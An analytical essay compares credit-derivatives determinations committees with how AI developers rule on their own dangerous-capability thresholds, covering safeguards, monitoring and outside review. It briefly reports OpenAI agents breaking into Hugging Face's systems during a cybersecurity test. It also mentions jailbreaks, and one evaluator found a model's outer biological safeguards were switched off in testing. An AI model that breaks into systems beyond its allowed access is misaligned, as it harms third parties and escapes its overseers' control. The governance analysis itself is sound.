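# Who rules that an AI capability threshold was crossed: lessons from the committees that decide credit events

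## Credit events and AI capability thresholds

Several AI companies have promised to apply specified safeguards, up to halting development, if one of their models reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. In most cases, the company that built the model also decides whether it has reached that level. Traders in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower gets into serious trouble over its debts, had a comparable problem because the buyer and seller could disagree about whether the trouble had happened. Since 2009, standing panels of trading firms called determinations committees have decided this for the whole market.

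### What a credit default swap pays

A credit default swap (CDS) has a buyer, a seller and a reference entity, which is the company or government whose debts the contract concerns. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and in return the seller pays the buyer if the reference entity suffers a credit event, as the standard contract defines it. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, publishes the definitions, and the current set dates from 2014.

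The main kinds of credit event are these:

- Bankruptcy: the borrower becomes insolvent or enters insolvency proceedings.
- Failure to pay: the borrower misses payments above a minimum amount and any grace period runs out.
- Restructuring: a borrower in weakening health changes the terms of its debt to the creditors' disadvantage, for example by cutting the interest or postponing repayment.
- Repudiation or moratorium: a government declares some of its debt invalid or stops paying it.
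- Obligation acceleration: a debt falls due early because the borrower has defaulted or done something similar.
- Governmental intervention: a public authority uses its legal powers to write down or convert debt, typically a failing bank's.

Few contracts include all of them. The parties choose which events to include, according to a question-and-answer note from ISDA, and in practice traders make the same choices for each type of borrower. Contracts on governments typically cover failure to pay, repudiation or moratorium, and restructuring. For American companies, the usual events are bankruptcy and failure to pay, according to *Credit Derivatives*, a guide by the law firm Kramer Levin. Restructuring has caused the most argument of the original events, according to *Laying down the ground rules*, an older trade-press article. That seems plausible, since someone has to decide whether the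 new terms are really worse.

Suppose an investor buys $10 million of protection on a company, and the company goes bankrupt. An auction of the company's debt then produces a single price, say 30% of face value. The seller owes the amount of protection multiplied by the shortfall from face value:

$10 million × (100% − 30%) = $7 million

An investor who also owns bonds with a face value of $10 million can sell them in the auction for $3 million and, with the $7 million from the swap, recover the full $10 million. The *Credit Event Auction Primer* from ICE, a company that runs exchanges and clearing houses, gives the same calculation with a price of 40%, so the swap pays $6 million and the bonds sell for $4 million. But a buyer of protection does not have to own any of the debt. A buyer without bonds gains the $7 million, less the fees, and the seller loses the same amount.

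The auction replaced an arrangement, normal until 2009, in which the buyer handed over some of the borrower's debt and received its face value in cash. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review it commissioned from the law firm Linklaters, explains that many buyers held no debt, so after a credit event they all looked for the cheapest bonds that qualified. Their buying drove up the price and reduced their payout. With an auction, everyone can settle in cash at one price. The market still uses auctions. For example, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DISH DBS Corporation Auction Settlement Terms* (2026) sets out the procedure for contracts on an American satellite television company.

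A yes-or-no ruling on whether a credit event occurred determines whether the seller pays anything. If the answer is yes, the auction then determines how much. In the example above, a change of one percentage point in the auction price changes the payment by $100,000, while the ruling determines whether the seller pays $7 million or nothing.

Usually nobody disputes whether a credit event has occurred. Before the committees existed, each pair of traders had to resolve any dispute themselves, and one side might refuse to settle the trade until they had. Many firms had bought protection from one trader and sold it to another, so a single refusal could hold up a chain of trades. A committee's ruling binds everyone who trades on the standard terms, which removes that danger.

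### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a specified capability, and to delay release or further development when the developer needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The "if" part is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky called a tripwire.

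His main example was a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of catastrophic power. His notes roughly define this person as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and the chance of success as above, for example, 10%. If a model crosses this tripwire, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so well that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

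Karnofsky thought the form of the promise had a political advantage. People who expected the dangerous ability to arrive soon could sign it, and so could people who expected it never to arrive, since the second group would be agreeing to little more than some testing. But he acknowledged that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing for large commercial gains, and that testers would probably never be able to rule out completely that a model had the ability. He thought the scheme's success would likely depend on regulation and on qualified outside auditors, who hardly existed at the time.

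Companies have since adopted the idea widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies publish their thresholds, tests (known as evaluations) and promised responses. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own, but the companies set different thresholds and attach different duties to them. There has been much less outside checking than Karnofsky hoped for. The report found few external assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks, and no standardised audits.

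The promises have also changed. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### One threshold and its promised response

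OpenAI has recently had to act on one of its most serious thresholds, the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability defined in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on security flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI promises to halt further development in response until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

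On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at this level. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue under monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

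OpenAI ruled more firmly on 1 September, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, and the *Safety overview* (2026) presented Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

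*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported delays and extra computing, not all of which resulted from the ruling. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that consumed by the use being monitored. OpenAI tied the two-week pause to an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. The monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, however, followed directly from the finding of 7 August.

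### The problem they share

A CDS and a safety framework both attach a large consequence to a written condition, and someone has to rule on whether the facts satisfy it. Linklaters broke the committees' work on such questions into steps: establish the facts, interpret the definitions, and apply the definitions to the facts. The Astra ruling involved the same steps. OpenAI had to find out what the model could do. It also had to settle what its own words meant, including whether success against a browser and an operating system amounts to "many" critical systems, or whether the model qualified by the other route. It then had to apply those definitions to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

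Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires judgment at every step, even with tests. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

The people affected also want different answers. A buyer of protection gains from a credit event and a seller loses. An AI company that finds a threshold crossed faces delay and expense, while people outside the company have reason to prefer caution. A company can still rule against its own interest. OpenAI's August announcement delayed a major product, and the company made it on evidence it called preliminary. But that is one case, and the most useful evidence for judging the arrangement would be close cases in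 which a company decided that a threshold had not been crossed, which outsiders are less likely to hear about.

Both systems also treat whether the condition holds and exactly what must follow as separate questions. In the credit market, a committee rules on the event and an auction sets the price. OpenAI itself answered both questions about Astra, ruling that the model had crossed the threshold and that the protections were sufficient.

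### Where the likeness runs out

Applying lessons from credit events to AI capability thresholds is an argument by analogy, and there are some large differences between the two. A rule that works well for defaulted debt may do nothing for AI, or do harm, so each of the committees' rules, such as who votes, what evidence counts and how an appeal works, needs to be tested separately.

A credit event moves money from the seller of credit protection to the buyer. Whichever way a committee rules, one side would have gained from the opposite ruling, so it had a reason to raise the question, gather evidence and complain about a bad answer. With a capability threshold, nobody is in the buyer's position. A positive ruling burdens the developer and protects third parties who signed nothing, receive no payout and usually won't know there was anything to decide. If a developer never asks whether its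 model has crossed a threshold, no counterparty has a financial reason to ask instead. An AI version of the committees would therefore have to assign someone to raise the question, which the credit market doesn't need to do.

The evidence also differs in how public it is. Bankruptcies and missed payments usually leave a public record, and ISDA (2012) described the committees' task as comparing publicly available facts with the terms of the contract. The evidence about Astra on 7 August consisted of expert assessments and OpenAI's internal evaluations of a model that the public could not use, so outsiders had very little to check the ruling against.

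A capability threshold is harder to judge than a bankruptcy, which happens on a particular day, because a model may have a capability without having shown it. Karnofsky pointed out that a model that fails a test might pass with better prompting, further training or more tools, and that a model that passes may only be repeating solutions it had memorised. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is therefore always somewhat provisional. A seller of credit protection does not pay just because a default cannot be ruled out, but AI companies have acted on this kind of doubt. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they had an early warning or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

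Parties to a CDS agree when they sign that the committee's rulings will apply to them, whereas a company can revise its own voluntary safety framework. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and OpenAI announced on 18 August, while it was still assessing Astra, that its framework would change. A trader would not accept a contract that the other side could rewrite, though there are good reasons to revise rules in a field this young.

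Finally, if a committee gets a credit event wrong, a known sum goes to the wrong party, and the error is about as bad in one direction as in the other, so the committee can reasonably treat buyer and seller alike. Errors about AI thresholds are less balanced. A company that wrongly finds that a model has crossed a threshold loses time and money, but if it wrongly finds that the model has not, strangers may be harmed. The harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A body that ruled on AI thresholds would therefore probably need to lean towards caution, and someone would have to decide how far.

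## How a credit determinations committee decides a case

### Before 2009

Until 2009, a buyer who believed a credit event had happened had to send the seller three notices. The first named the credit event, the second cited public information confirming it, and the third listed the bonds or loans the buyer would hand over. The seller owed nothing until the right notices arrived, so a buyer could lose the payout through a clerical mistake. Firms had to repeat this for every contract, which was a lot of work for those with many trading partners, as Linklaters noted in ISDA's 2024 review.

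If the seller disputed the event, the buyer might have to go to court. This was most dangerous for a firm in the middle of a chain of trades. Suppose a dealer sells $10 million of protection on a company to a hedge fund and buys the same protection from an insurer. The company then agrees new terms with its creditors, and it is debatable whether these amount to a restructuring. The hedge fund serves its notices and the dealer pays it $7 million. The dealer then serves notices on the insurer, which reads the definition differently and refuses to pay. The dealer thought its two contracts cancelled out, but it has lost $7 million unless it wins in court. ISDA warned in its 2012 history of the committees that mismatches like this across the market would make cascading failures much more likely.

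The two contracts could also settle by different methods. Before March 2009, dealers had held more than 25 auctions after large defaults, but each firm decided after each default whether to take part. A dealer might therefore settle one contract at the auction price and the matching contract by exchanging bonds worth a different amount. In March 2008, a US presidential working group warned of disruption if a major firm stayed out of an auction. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators pressed the industry to write auctions into the standard contract.

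### Why the market needed a single answer

ISDA says the committees were set up because compulsory auctions needed someone to run them. While auctions were voluntary, a firm that disliked the terms could stay out. Once firms had agreed in advance to settle by auction, they lost that protection, so they wanted a formal process for deciding whether to hold an auction and which debts to include. Someone also had to decide first whether a credit event had occurred.

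Regulators also wanted CDS trades to go through clearing houses. A clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so that neither depends on the other's solvency. This puts it in the same position as the dealer in the example above, but for a large part of the market. Its contracts cancel out only if their terms are identical and everyone interprets them the same way. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), wrote in *Strengthening DC Governance* that CDS could not be cleared without a single, industry-wide determination. Clearing houses now handle the vast majority of CDS, according to Linklaters.

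ISDA ran the drafting of the committees' rules from January to March 2009, taking comments from regulators, dealers and investment firms. New contracts could include the rules from the start, but existing ones needed amending. The industry amended them through the Big Bang Protocol, which 2,092 firms and other market participants signed. A second round that July, the Small Bang, extended auctions to restructurings and drew 2,612 signatories. There are five committees, covering the Americas; Europe, the Middle East and Africa; Japan; the rest of Asia; and Australia and New Zealand.

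Dealers probably found it easier to agree in 2009 because they signed before knowing which side of future disputes they would be on. Each could expect to be a buyer in some and a seller in others, so it had reason to want a process that was fair to both. An AI developer knows in advance which ruling it will prefer, because a ruling that its model has crossed a threshold will always cost it more than a ruling that it hasn't. It may still want a fair process, for example to hold its competitors to the same standard, but it has less reason to be neutral about where the threshold is set.

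### Asking a question

Anyone with a credit derivative on the standard terms, or a clearing house with open contracts, can ask a committee to rule. The request goes to the committee's secretary, a job that ISDA originally did itself. In June 2026, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global, a financial data company, had been chosen as the committees' new administrator.

The request must describe the issue and, for a credit event, include some supporting public information. The description can be very short. In May 2023, someone asked whether a bankruptcy credit event had occurred at Credit Suisse Group, the Swiss bank's parent company, and attached more than a thousand pages. The asker did not have to say which facts mattered, so the committee had to find them. Linklaters recommended a checklist where the asker would give a document and page number for each element of the alleged event.

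Since October 2009, people who submit questions have been able to stay anonymous to everyone but the secretary, and most do. A firm that openly asks whether a borrower has defaulted gives the market a strong hint about its position. A bank may also be reluctant to ask publicly about a client.

At least one voting member must then agree to consider the question, or two if the asker is anonymous. A voting member that asks the question counts towards this number. The secretary keeps the names of those who agree confidential. Under the rules of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, the question fails if too few members have agreed by 5 p.m. on the second business day after the secretary told them of it. This step is meant to keep out questions that matter to only a few traders. Since 2012, questions that a clearing house asks under its own name, about a borrower whose contracts it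 clears, have skipped this step.

Many of the people Linklaters consulted thought that questions about heavily traded borrowers should also be accepted automatically. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025), a body of dealers, investment firms and market infrastructure companies that took charge of the rules in July 2025, asked for a draft rule to do this in December 2025. Automatic acceptance could be abused, because news that a determinations committee will consider a question can move prices. In February 2026, the Governance Committee's members discussed how to prevent abuse without causing delay. The resulting draft, in the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), would cover borrowers whose contracts are cleared or belong to a CDS index, unless a determinations committee was already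 considering a related question. In late October 2026, the determinations committees' website still presented the changes as drafts.

The existing rule makes it much easier to open a case than to decide one. When all 15 seats are filled, one member can put a question from a named asker before the committee, but 12 must agree on the answer. A majority that would rather not discuss an awkward case therefore cannot keep it off the agenda just by staying silent. A panel ruling on AI thresholds could use the same arrangement.

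### The 60-day window

A committee can find a credit event only if the event occurred no more than 60 days before the secretary had both the question and the necessary public information. For an event on 1 March, both must arrive by 30 April. If the question arrives on 20 April but the information arrives on 5 May, the committee cannot find a credit event.

This gives buyers a strong reason to ask promptly and send adequate evidence the first time, and it means sellers don't have to worry indefinitely about old events. The committee's delays do not use up the window, because a valid question suspends the time limit for settlement. ISDA says the contracts work this way so that no committee member can profit by delaying a decision.

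A deadline like this would be hard to defend for AI capabilities. If testers discover in June that a model released in January can help someone build a weapon, the five-month delay does not make the model less dangerous.

### Meetings and the binding vote

The secretary turns the request into a specific question, using standard wording where possible. If no standard wording fits, the secretary should normally write a yes-or-no question that does not suggest an answer. The secretary can also split the question into parts. For a restructuring, one part might be whether the change in the debt's terms resulted from the borrower's worsening finances. A simple majority of the committee can change the wording.

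Members usually meet by telephone or video. In the Americas, if the secretary tells members of a question on a Monday morning and enough of them accept it by 4 p.m., the first meeting is at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. The committee must vote by 5 p.m. on Thursday unless it agrees to extend the deadline. At least 80% of the voting members must attend the first meeting, including three non-dealers. If too few attend, the requirement drops to 60% for the next meeting, and then to 50%. There were only three non-dealer members in 2024, so any one of them could delay a first meeting by not attending.

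Each firm has one vote, and its representative must be able to cast it without seeking approval from colleagues. A firm can abstain only if the case concerns the firm itself or an affiliate. A firm that misses two meetings with binding votes in a term loses its seat. ISDA says this rule prevents members from attending only when a case affects them.

Different decisions need different levels of support. The main ones, under the general rules and the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 3 (Resolutions of a Convened DC)* (2020), are:

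| Decision | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Consider a question from a named asker | One voting member |
| Consider a question from an anonymous asker | Two voting members |
| Fix the date on which the question and public information had both arrived | Simple majority |
| Rule on whether a credit event occurred | 80% of votes |
| Dismiss a question | 80% of votes |
| Extend the deadline for the vote | 80% of votes |
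| Hold an auction, where the rules do not require one | Simple majority |

The 80% rule applies to a "no" as well as to a "yes". In 2009, nine members of a committee voted that the Mexican cement company CEMEX had not suffered a credit event and six voted that it had. Nine of fifteen votes fell short of 80%, so the question went to three outside reviewers. In 2024, most of the committees had 12 voting members, so a ruling needed ten votes.

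Committees rarely split. By March 2012 they had considered more than 900 questions of all kinds and decided about 96% of them unanimously. ISDA said in a later Q&A that a committee had failed to reach 80% only twice in nearly six years, and Linklaters counted four external reviews by 2024. ISDA's explanation is that most cases are simple, such as whether a company has filed for bankruptcy. That surely explains most of the agreement, but Linklaters also heard that members were reluctant to vote in a minority, because other firms had criticised those who did or accused them of voting for their own profit. Linklaters found no evidence that anyone had voted against their real view, but it thought the wish for unanimity slowed difficult cases.

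### The published result and the auction

The secretary publishes the decision and each firm's vote on the committees' website. The committees have also published statements about their meetings since 2012, but investment firms complained to Linklaters that some statements did not explain the reasoning clearly, and that committees sometimes rejected or dismissed a question without giving any reason.

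Under the 2026 draft changes, committees would try to publish the main factors behind each decision, except where the reason is obvious or the committee is following an approach it has already explained. The statements would not attribute views to particular members, and they would include dissenting views only if the voting members unanimously agreed. This seems unfortunate, since the losing arguments are often what the next person to ask a question most needs to see. The timing of announcements has also caused complaints, and at the February meeting members of the Governance Committee suggested publishing important decisions at least an hour after the market closes, so that traders have time to digest them.

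If the committee rules that a credit event occurred, it normally holds an auction. It must hold one if at least 300 of the affected contracts are outstanding and at least five of the committee's dealers are parties to them. Otherwise, a simple majority decides whether to hold one. By default, the auction takes place three business days before the 30th day after the request, so a complete request received on Monday 1 June 2026 would lead to an auction on Friday 26 June.

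Meanwhile, the committee decides which of the borrower's debts count. It publishes a preliminary list at least 15 business days before the auction, and other traders have two days to propose additions. The committee then publishes a revised list, and anyone eligible to ask a question has three days to challenge what is on it or missing from it. The auction price depends on which debts are included. If the committee finds that no debt qualifies, it can set the price at 100% of face value, so the seller pays nothing even though a credit event has occurred.

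### Yes, no and dismissed

A "yes" binds everyone on the standard terms, and buyers no longer need to send notices. A "no" is equally binding, so a buyer cannot then claim payment from the seller for the same event. The committee can also dismiss a question for any reason if 80% of the votes are in favour. A dismissal is not a finding about whether the event happened, so buyers can return to the old system and send notices to their sellers one at a time. They can do the same if no member agrees to consider the question.

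In August 2017, the committee for Asia outside Japan dismissed a question about whether Noble Group, a commodities trading company, had suffered a credit event. Some traders then tried to settle their contracts through notices, and the committee had to return to the case to interpret the definitions and decide whether such notices could be valid. Linklaters cites the committee's September decision as an example of how hard it can be to prove from public information that a guarantee meets the contract's definition.

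A return to private notices may do little harm when a borrower has few contracts outstanding, but for a widely traded borrower it would recreate the disputes that the committees exist to prevent. The rules therefore give clearing houses some protection. When a clearing house asks about a borrower on which it clears contracts, the committee can dismiss the question only if information is lacking or the question is premature. The clearing house cannot treat the dismissal as permission to decide the question itself.

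A committee may not have enough evidence to decide whether a credit event occurred. If it says no, it implies that nothing happened. If it dismisses the question, private disputes can start again, and if it keeps adjourning, it looks indecisive. Linklaters proposed a fourth option, a verdict of "not proven", which would stop buyers from sending notices but let anyone eligible reopen the case with new evidence. The draft changes of March 2026 did not include it.

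A "not proven" verdict probably suits AI capabilities better than debts, because a negative finding about a model is so provisional. But the verdict needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. In the CDS market, the seller keeps its money. The AI equivalent would be to release the model without the extra safeguards until someone proves that it is dangerous, which could be a very bad default.

### Speed, volume and accuracy

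By May 2012, the committees had received 83 questions about whether a credit event had occurred and had answered yes to 63 of them. They decided clear cases quickly. As of that March, the average time from question to announcement was one day for the ten most recent credit events in the Americas, three days for the ten most recent in Europe, and five days for the five most recent in Asia and Oceania. These averages exclude questions that the committees rejected, dismissed or answered with a "no".

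More recent figures are less impressive, though they are not directly comparable because they include questions such as which company inherits a borrower's contracts after a merger. In the five years before the 2024 review, the committees received 142 questions of all kinds. They answered about 20% within seven days and about 57% within 30 days. Around 60 questions took longer than a month, and some took several months, with repeated adjournments and little explanation. There seem to be no published totals since the review.

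Linklaters pointed out that even several months is fast compared with a court case or arbitration. Speed is especially valuable here because the price of a contract can swing on rumours while the market waits for a decision. Many of the people consulted wanted quick decisions, but not if the speed led to mistakes.

It is harder to say how often the committees' decisions are right. Linklaters found a broad consensus that the committees generally reach the result that most informed observers would consider correct. But nine of the roughly two dozen organisations it interviewed were committee members, who might be expected to think so, and others, such as the regulators, were in no position to judge. Linklaters argued that the consultation would have revealed any general feeling that the committees often got things wrong. This is fairly reasonable, as the interviewees spoke frankly on other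 subjects. However, ISDA had asked Linklaters not to review the substance of any decision, so nobody went back through the cases to check.

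## How AI companies rule on their own thresholds

The developer decides when to test a model against a threshold, without anyone filing a question to start the process, and people inside the company decide what the results mean. The public usually learns the answer from a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features that companies' policies share, though the details vary a lot between companies.

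### Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds for the existing ASL-2 safeguards to suffice. The company could also release a model that had passed a threshold, once it had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and assessed the model again. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic's staff ran the tests and wrote a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. GovAI traces the officer's post back to the first version of the policy.

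Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these rules on 22 May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its plans for these safeguards, outlined in October 2024, included software to check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help).

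This ruling resembles the "not proven" verdict that Linklaters proposed for credit committees, but the default was the opposite, because the safeguards applied while the question was still open.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave a bigger role to Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has separate sections on how Anthropic selects outside reviewers, what access they get and what the company may redact. Later in April 2026, Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers could make a bad report harder to defend,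 but they don't let the trust change a ruling.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review a model goes through before staff can use it and the risks of some unreleased models. It also includes a short review of the company's misalignment risk assessment, but this was written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, so it is not an independent second opinion.

In November 2026, Anthropic ruled twice on its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two rulings. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing on 10 November, it told prospective investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based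 that determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. That seems right, but it is awkward for anyone who relies on system cards to learn about threshold rulings, since someone who read only the card would have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. The filing may have been more direct because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while the public has no similar recourse over a system card.

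On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers holding it back at signs of trouble, by choice or because they have to. This concern is broader than any one threshold, and it is not clear that the ruling of 10 November led to the pause.

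### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. As OpenAI set out in April 2025, its leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. The board can also reverse a decision. Everyone involved below board level works for OpenAI.

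OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology, High roughly means that a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and Critical that it could help an expert make a new one.

OpenAI first ruled a model High in biology on 17 July 2025. The model was ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had prepared in June by strengthening its safeguards and expanding its tests as its models approached the threshold.

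Such rulings have since become routine. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High in biology and cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement, its category for models that can speed up AI research. A few weeks later it updated two of the models, and in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* it repeated the ruling and kept the same safeguards.

The Astra ruling took more work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests that seem to have mattered most, which OpenAI's own experts supervised. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to give it hints. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also broke the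 security of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details because some systems might still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. Its staff wrote an internal report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided that they were. OpenAI gave the public a summary that left out details that might help attackers. Two days before the release, it reported that in one set of tests Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards back up the refusals. But the threshold's definition doesn't indicate whether 91.5% is enough, so the company had to use its judgment.

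OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment. During research, OpenAI mainly relies on keeping the model contained. Before and during staff use, it tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and monitors it closely. At release, it adds protections against misuse by the public. Astra went through a version of this process. It had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was restricted for a period before wider access.

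OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Adding this earlier checkpoint is sensible because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI described full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration.

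OpenAI has a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle cross a threshold in one and not in the other.

### What outsiders do at OpenAI

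Outside organisations test OpenAI's models and advise the company, but they do not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

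SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its outer layer of biological safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along. Outside testing can therefore improve a model's safeguards in the weeks before a release, even though the testers have no vote on the release or the threshold.

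OpenAI has also started letting some outsiders work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, with rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. They evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is not quite the same as ruling on capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes another outside group, the Frontier Risk Council, which would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse, starting with cybersecurity.

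The US government also influenced how OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, though OpenAI still made the threshold rulings. The government asked the company to begin with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed and told the government who was taking part.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. Under its February 2025 framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, the company would assess how close the model was to the critical level and write a response plan. Internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, would then review and approve the plan. A revision that September extended some of the reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

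In August 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added safeguards. Outsiders could use a published alert as a sign that a ruling may be coming. The credit market has nothing quite like it, although the price of protection usually rises before a default.

Meta's framework of February 2025 tied its thresholds to outcomes. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophes the framework described, Meta would stop development. If the model would give significant help without being enough on its own, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. Senior people at Meta made the decision, which was harder than judging the model's abilities alone because they also had to judge what an attacker could already do without it.

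In August 2025, xAI set numerical limits for deployment. Under one of them, it would deploy a system that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about topics such as biological weapons. This limit is easy to check, but it measures whether the safeguards work rather than what the model could do without them, so a very dangerous model would pass if it usually refused.

### Rulings since May 2025

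The table lists the main published rulings discussed here. The November 2026 rulings on GPT-6.2 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quoted and criticised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The rulings on biology and AI self-improvement for GPT-6 Astra appeared with that model's release.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Ruling | Made by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
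| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards at release |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as High | OpenAI | Biological safeguards at release |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Reached | Google DeepMind | Extra safeguards |
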